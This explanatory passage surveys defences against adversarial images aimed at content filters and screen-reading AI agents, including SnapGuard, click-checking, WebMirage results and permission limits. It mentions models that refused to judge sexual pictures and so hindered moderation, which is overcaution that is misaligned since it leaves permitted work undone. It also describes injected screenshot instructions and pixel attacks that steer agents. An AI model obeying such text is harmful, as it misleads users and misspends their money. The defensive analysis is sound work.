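Adversarial training protects against small pixel changes, but people who evade upload filters often make large, visible ones. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) presents a test built from 22 kinds of these larger changes, including overlays, textures, colour changes and pictures placed inside other pictures. They resemble changes Google had seen in attempts to evade its image filters.

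The researchers applied the disguises to ImageNet photographs and grouped the labels into 16 broad categories, because a heavy disguise may leave a dog recognisable but hide its breed. They then looked for settings that misled a strong classifier while leaving at least 48 of 50 sample pictures recognisable to a person.

Developers may train on 19 of the disguises, and the other three are only for testing. A model gets credit for a picture only if it classifies all three test versions correctly, because a real uploader can try several disguises and needs only one to work.

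Training on disguised pictures made even small models accurate on the disguises used in training, without reducing their accuracy on ordinary pictures. The models improved much less on three unfamiliar disguises. A large network trained on all 19 training disguises did clearly worse on those three than bigger or newer models that had never trained on disguised pictures. Adding more disguises to the training helped mainly when a new one resembled a test disguise. Four training methods designed for unfamiliar data brought no significant improvement.

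Adversarial training at 4/255 made models worse at recognising disguised pictures, so a platform can't assume that a high RobustBench score means better moderation. Stimberg and colleagues fixed the disguises in advance instead of adapting them to each model, so a determined uploader could find harder ones.

### More views, fewer queries and human reviewers

A moderator can also check several versions of an upload. VModA, a moderation system from Bao and colleagues, enlarges the picture until its longer side is 2,048 pixels, extracts any text, and finds the objects and people. It then gives the model an enlarged view of each region beside the whole picture, with lines marking where the region belongs. This helps it detect prohibited content in a small corner or a collage. If these checks find nothing, the system obtains descriptions of the picture's wider meaning and checks those too.

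The researchers report accuracy up to 54.3% higher than that of existing tools. They designed the system for simple tactics, so the result doesn't show that it resists optimised perturbations. They also had to work around models that refused to judge sexual pictures, which shows that a model's safety training can interfere with moderation.

Checking more views can also cause more false alarms. If each view of a harmless picture has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, five views have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Real errors are probably correlated, which would make the increase smaller.

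Query limits work against attackers who need many answers from the target, and withholding scores increases the number they need. If a service allowed each account 100 near-identical pictures a day, Ilyas and colleagues' median search would take about 116 account-days if the model returned scores and 27,000 if it returned only a label.

Limiting uploads per account would have done little against the largest campaign of disguised pornographic advertisements, which used almost one account per picture. But most of the pictures were variants of the same image, so comparing uploads across accounts might have exposed the campaign. Neither measure stops someone from preparing a picture on public models and uploading it once.

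Human reviewers can catch faint perturbations and many crude disguises, because they still recognise the content. But they must see the same version as the audience. A reviewer who checks an HDR file on an ordinary monitor sees only the harmless base picture.

Reviewers can also check only a small share of uploads. Jain and colleagues estimated that a service the size of WhatsApp would have a million false hash matches a day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take more than 8,300 hours a day, or about 1,040 eight-hour shifts.

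The four measures therefore cover different attacks:

| Measure | Works mainly against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training on disguised pictures | Familiar overlays, textures and edits | New disguises and optimised perturbations |
| Checking several views | Small details, illusions and files that programs decode differently | Alterations that mislead the model in every view |
| Query limits | Searches that need thousands of answers | Pictures prepared on other models |
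| Human review | Changes that people can see past | Pictures that no filter or user reports |

### Detecting attacks in screenshots

An agent's software can check each screenshot before the model acts on it. *SnapGuard* describes a fast detector that needs no large model. The detector first measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels across the page, and flags the screenshot if the variance of these changes is below 4,450. It does this because the researchers found that malicious content tends to make a page smoother. Two harmless examples had variances of about 17,000, while two malicious ones had 457 and 2,672.

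The detector also looks for hidden instructions. It inverts the nearly white areas, where pale text is hard to read, then runs text recognition on the original and inverted versions. It searches the combined text for phrases that ask for a click or a password, or that tell the agent to ignore its task.

In tests on 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless pictures, the defence detected 66% of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 9% of harmless pictures. The false alarm rate was 14% for screenshots. A check took 1.81 seconds, compared with 14.5 seconds when the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for attacks.

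Detection rates differed widely between attacks, which the average does not show. GPT-4o caught 80% to 93% of the attacks in each type that used written instructions or pop-ups, but at most 4% in each type that used optimised pixels. SnapGuard did better on the pixel attacks. It caught 53% of those from WebInject, and 75% of Wu's altered pictures in their embedded-image form but only 13% in their screenshot form. A small altered photograph probably has little effect on measurements taken over a whole page.

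The researchers added random noise to the screenshots and found that the detector still worked. This tests how the detector handles poor image quality, but not whether it can stop an attacker who knows about it and searches for a picture that passes both checks.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a very accurate detector can be impractical if almost every screenshot is harmless. Suppose an attacker has altered 1 screenshot in 100,000, and a detector catches 99% of altered screenshots but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million screenshots:

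- 100 are altered, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 99,999 of them.

This makes about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. In general, the probability that a flagged screenshot is altered is

rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

where r is the share of altered screenshots, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Here it comes to about 0.1%. To get only one false alarm for each true one, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. SnapGuard's average rates would give about 13,600 false alarms for each true one.

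The false alarms also add up during a task. If the errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per screenshot gives an agent that takes 50 screenshots about a 39% chance of at least one interruption.

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often agents encounter such pictures. On a website where many sellers cheat, the rate could be far higher, which would make the alarms more useful. Having a second model check each alarm adds little work, but stopping the task each time would make the agent almost useless.

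### Checking the click instead of the page

Another approach checks what the agent is about to do. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where an agent clicks something other than what it meant to, whether because of a simple mistake, a tampered screenshot, or a screen that changes before the click arrives. The title adapts a security term for a program tricked into misusing its permissions.

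Their program runs separately from the agent and checks each click. It compares the part of the screen around the click with stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls, and the agent's written reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. It blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger.

The researchers tested a version of this on 260 screenshots from 26 professional programs, using one correct click and three simulated mistakes per screenshot. It blocked 87.4% of the mistakes and allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks, taking about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre processor. If errors were independent, a task of 20 correct clicks would have about a 9% chance of finishing without any being blocked.

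In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send", the picture check caught no dangerous clicks because the buttons looked the same whatever the agent was sending. The reasoning check separated all the dangerous cases from the safe ones, but it depends on examples from the same kind of work. When the researchers used examples from another setting, it blocked every harmless instruction.

This design could catch a click that MissClick had pushed onto a restricted button, but it can't check typed text, so it would miss the harmful command in *AgentHijack*. It would probably also allow WebMirage's click, because choosing a product is an ordinary action and the misled agent may describe the product as a good match. Liu and colleagues did not test the design against attackers who try to fool the checker itself. Like a second hash on the server, a separate check protects best when the attacker can't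 optimise against it.

### WebMirage against existing defences

Han and colleagues tested seven defences that other researchers had proposed or that use common image processing, then designed an eighth to counter their own attack. Ordinary accuracy is the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack. It is 100% before any defence is added because the researchers kept only tasks that the undefended agent could do.

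| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Blur | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| WebSentinel (looks for injected text) | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency check (compares separate captions) | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard (judges the risk of an action) | 100.0% | 91.9% |
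| Random item labels, shopping tasks only | 15.9% | 11.7% |

The researchers did not optimise the photographs to survive blur, compression or noise. An adaptive attacker could include these steps in the search, so the success rates may be lower than such an attacker could achieve. The three agent defences check for signs such as written instructions or an obviously risky action, but this attack can work without them.

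The last defence replaces item labels such as "A" with random six-character codes at every step, so an alteration that pushes the model towards "A" should stop working. Attack success on shopping tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agent could no longer do its ordinary tasks either. The low rate is weak evidence of protection, because an agent that can hardly name any item correctly will seldom name the attacker's. On two of the five models, the attack still succeeded slightly more often than ordinary tasks did. Training models to use random codes might restore their accuracy, but it might also make the attack effective again.

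### Page code as a second source

A page's code can contradict what a model reads from a photograph, as in the earlier example of the black phone misread as white. Software can also read the exact price and web address from the code instead of from a screenshot.

Giving the model the page's code isn't enough. In one of WebMirage's tests, the agent received the page's accessibility data along with the screenshot and still chose the attacker's product 96.2% of the time. With numbered marks on the screenshot instead, the rate was 95.8%. A separate program that compares the chosen item's title and price with the user's request would use the code more reliably, at least for requests that are easy to state in words.

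Page code can also be misleading. Facebook has disguised the "Sponsored" labels in its code, and the EIA attack adds instructions to the text an agent reads. A dishonest seller may supply both the product title and the photograph, so agreement between them proves little. A better check is to use information the seller can't edit, such as the shop's own record of the price at checkout.

### Limiting what a misreading can cause

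Developers can also accept that an agent will sometimes misread the screen, and restrict what it can do. Permissions can keep a shopping agent out of the terminal and limit its spending. A confirmation step lets the user see a purchase before it goes through. Developers can also have the agent take actions that can be corrected later, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it.

These limits apply however the attacker misled the model, and they also help when the agent makes an ordinary mistake. Roughly, the expected harm is

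chance of meeting an altered picture × chance of a wrong action × chance that the action goes through × damage

Making the model robust lowers an attack's success rate, while permissions, confirmation and reversibility lower the chance that a wrong action goes through and the loss if it does. Suppose an altered photograph affects 1 purchase in 10,000, and the attack succeeds 90% of the time and costs the user $500. The expected loss is 4.5 cents per purchase. Halving the success rate lowers it to 2.25 cents. If users instead reject 80% of the wrong purchases and recover 90% of the money from the rest, it falls to 0.09 cents. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how modest limits can reduce harm more than a large improvement in the model.

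Asking the user to confirm an action is particularly useful against adversarial examples, because the user sees the photograph as it really looks. A user who asked for a white phone can notice that the agent has chosen a black one. But if the attacker's product matches the request and is only worse than one the user never saw, the user may notice nothing wrong. People who have to approve every click may also stop reading the requests, so confirmation is more useful if the agent asks for it only before steps such as payments, messages and deletions.

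Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful, and the restrictions can't block an action that the task requires. In *AgentHijack*, every user task needed the terminal, so a ban on terminals would have stopped the user's work along with the attack. A narrower rule could let the agent install a named program but block access to private keys. Some harm also can't be undone, since nobody can recall a password once an attacker has it.

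Such limits are harder to apply in moderation, where the task itself is to decide whether to allow or remove a picture. A platform can hide a doubtful upload while a reviewer checks it and restore it after an appeal, which limits the harm when the filter wrongly flags a picture. But a prohibited picture that the filter misses may reach thousands of people before anyone reports it, so platforms depend more on accurate recognition than a well-restricted agent does.
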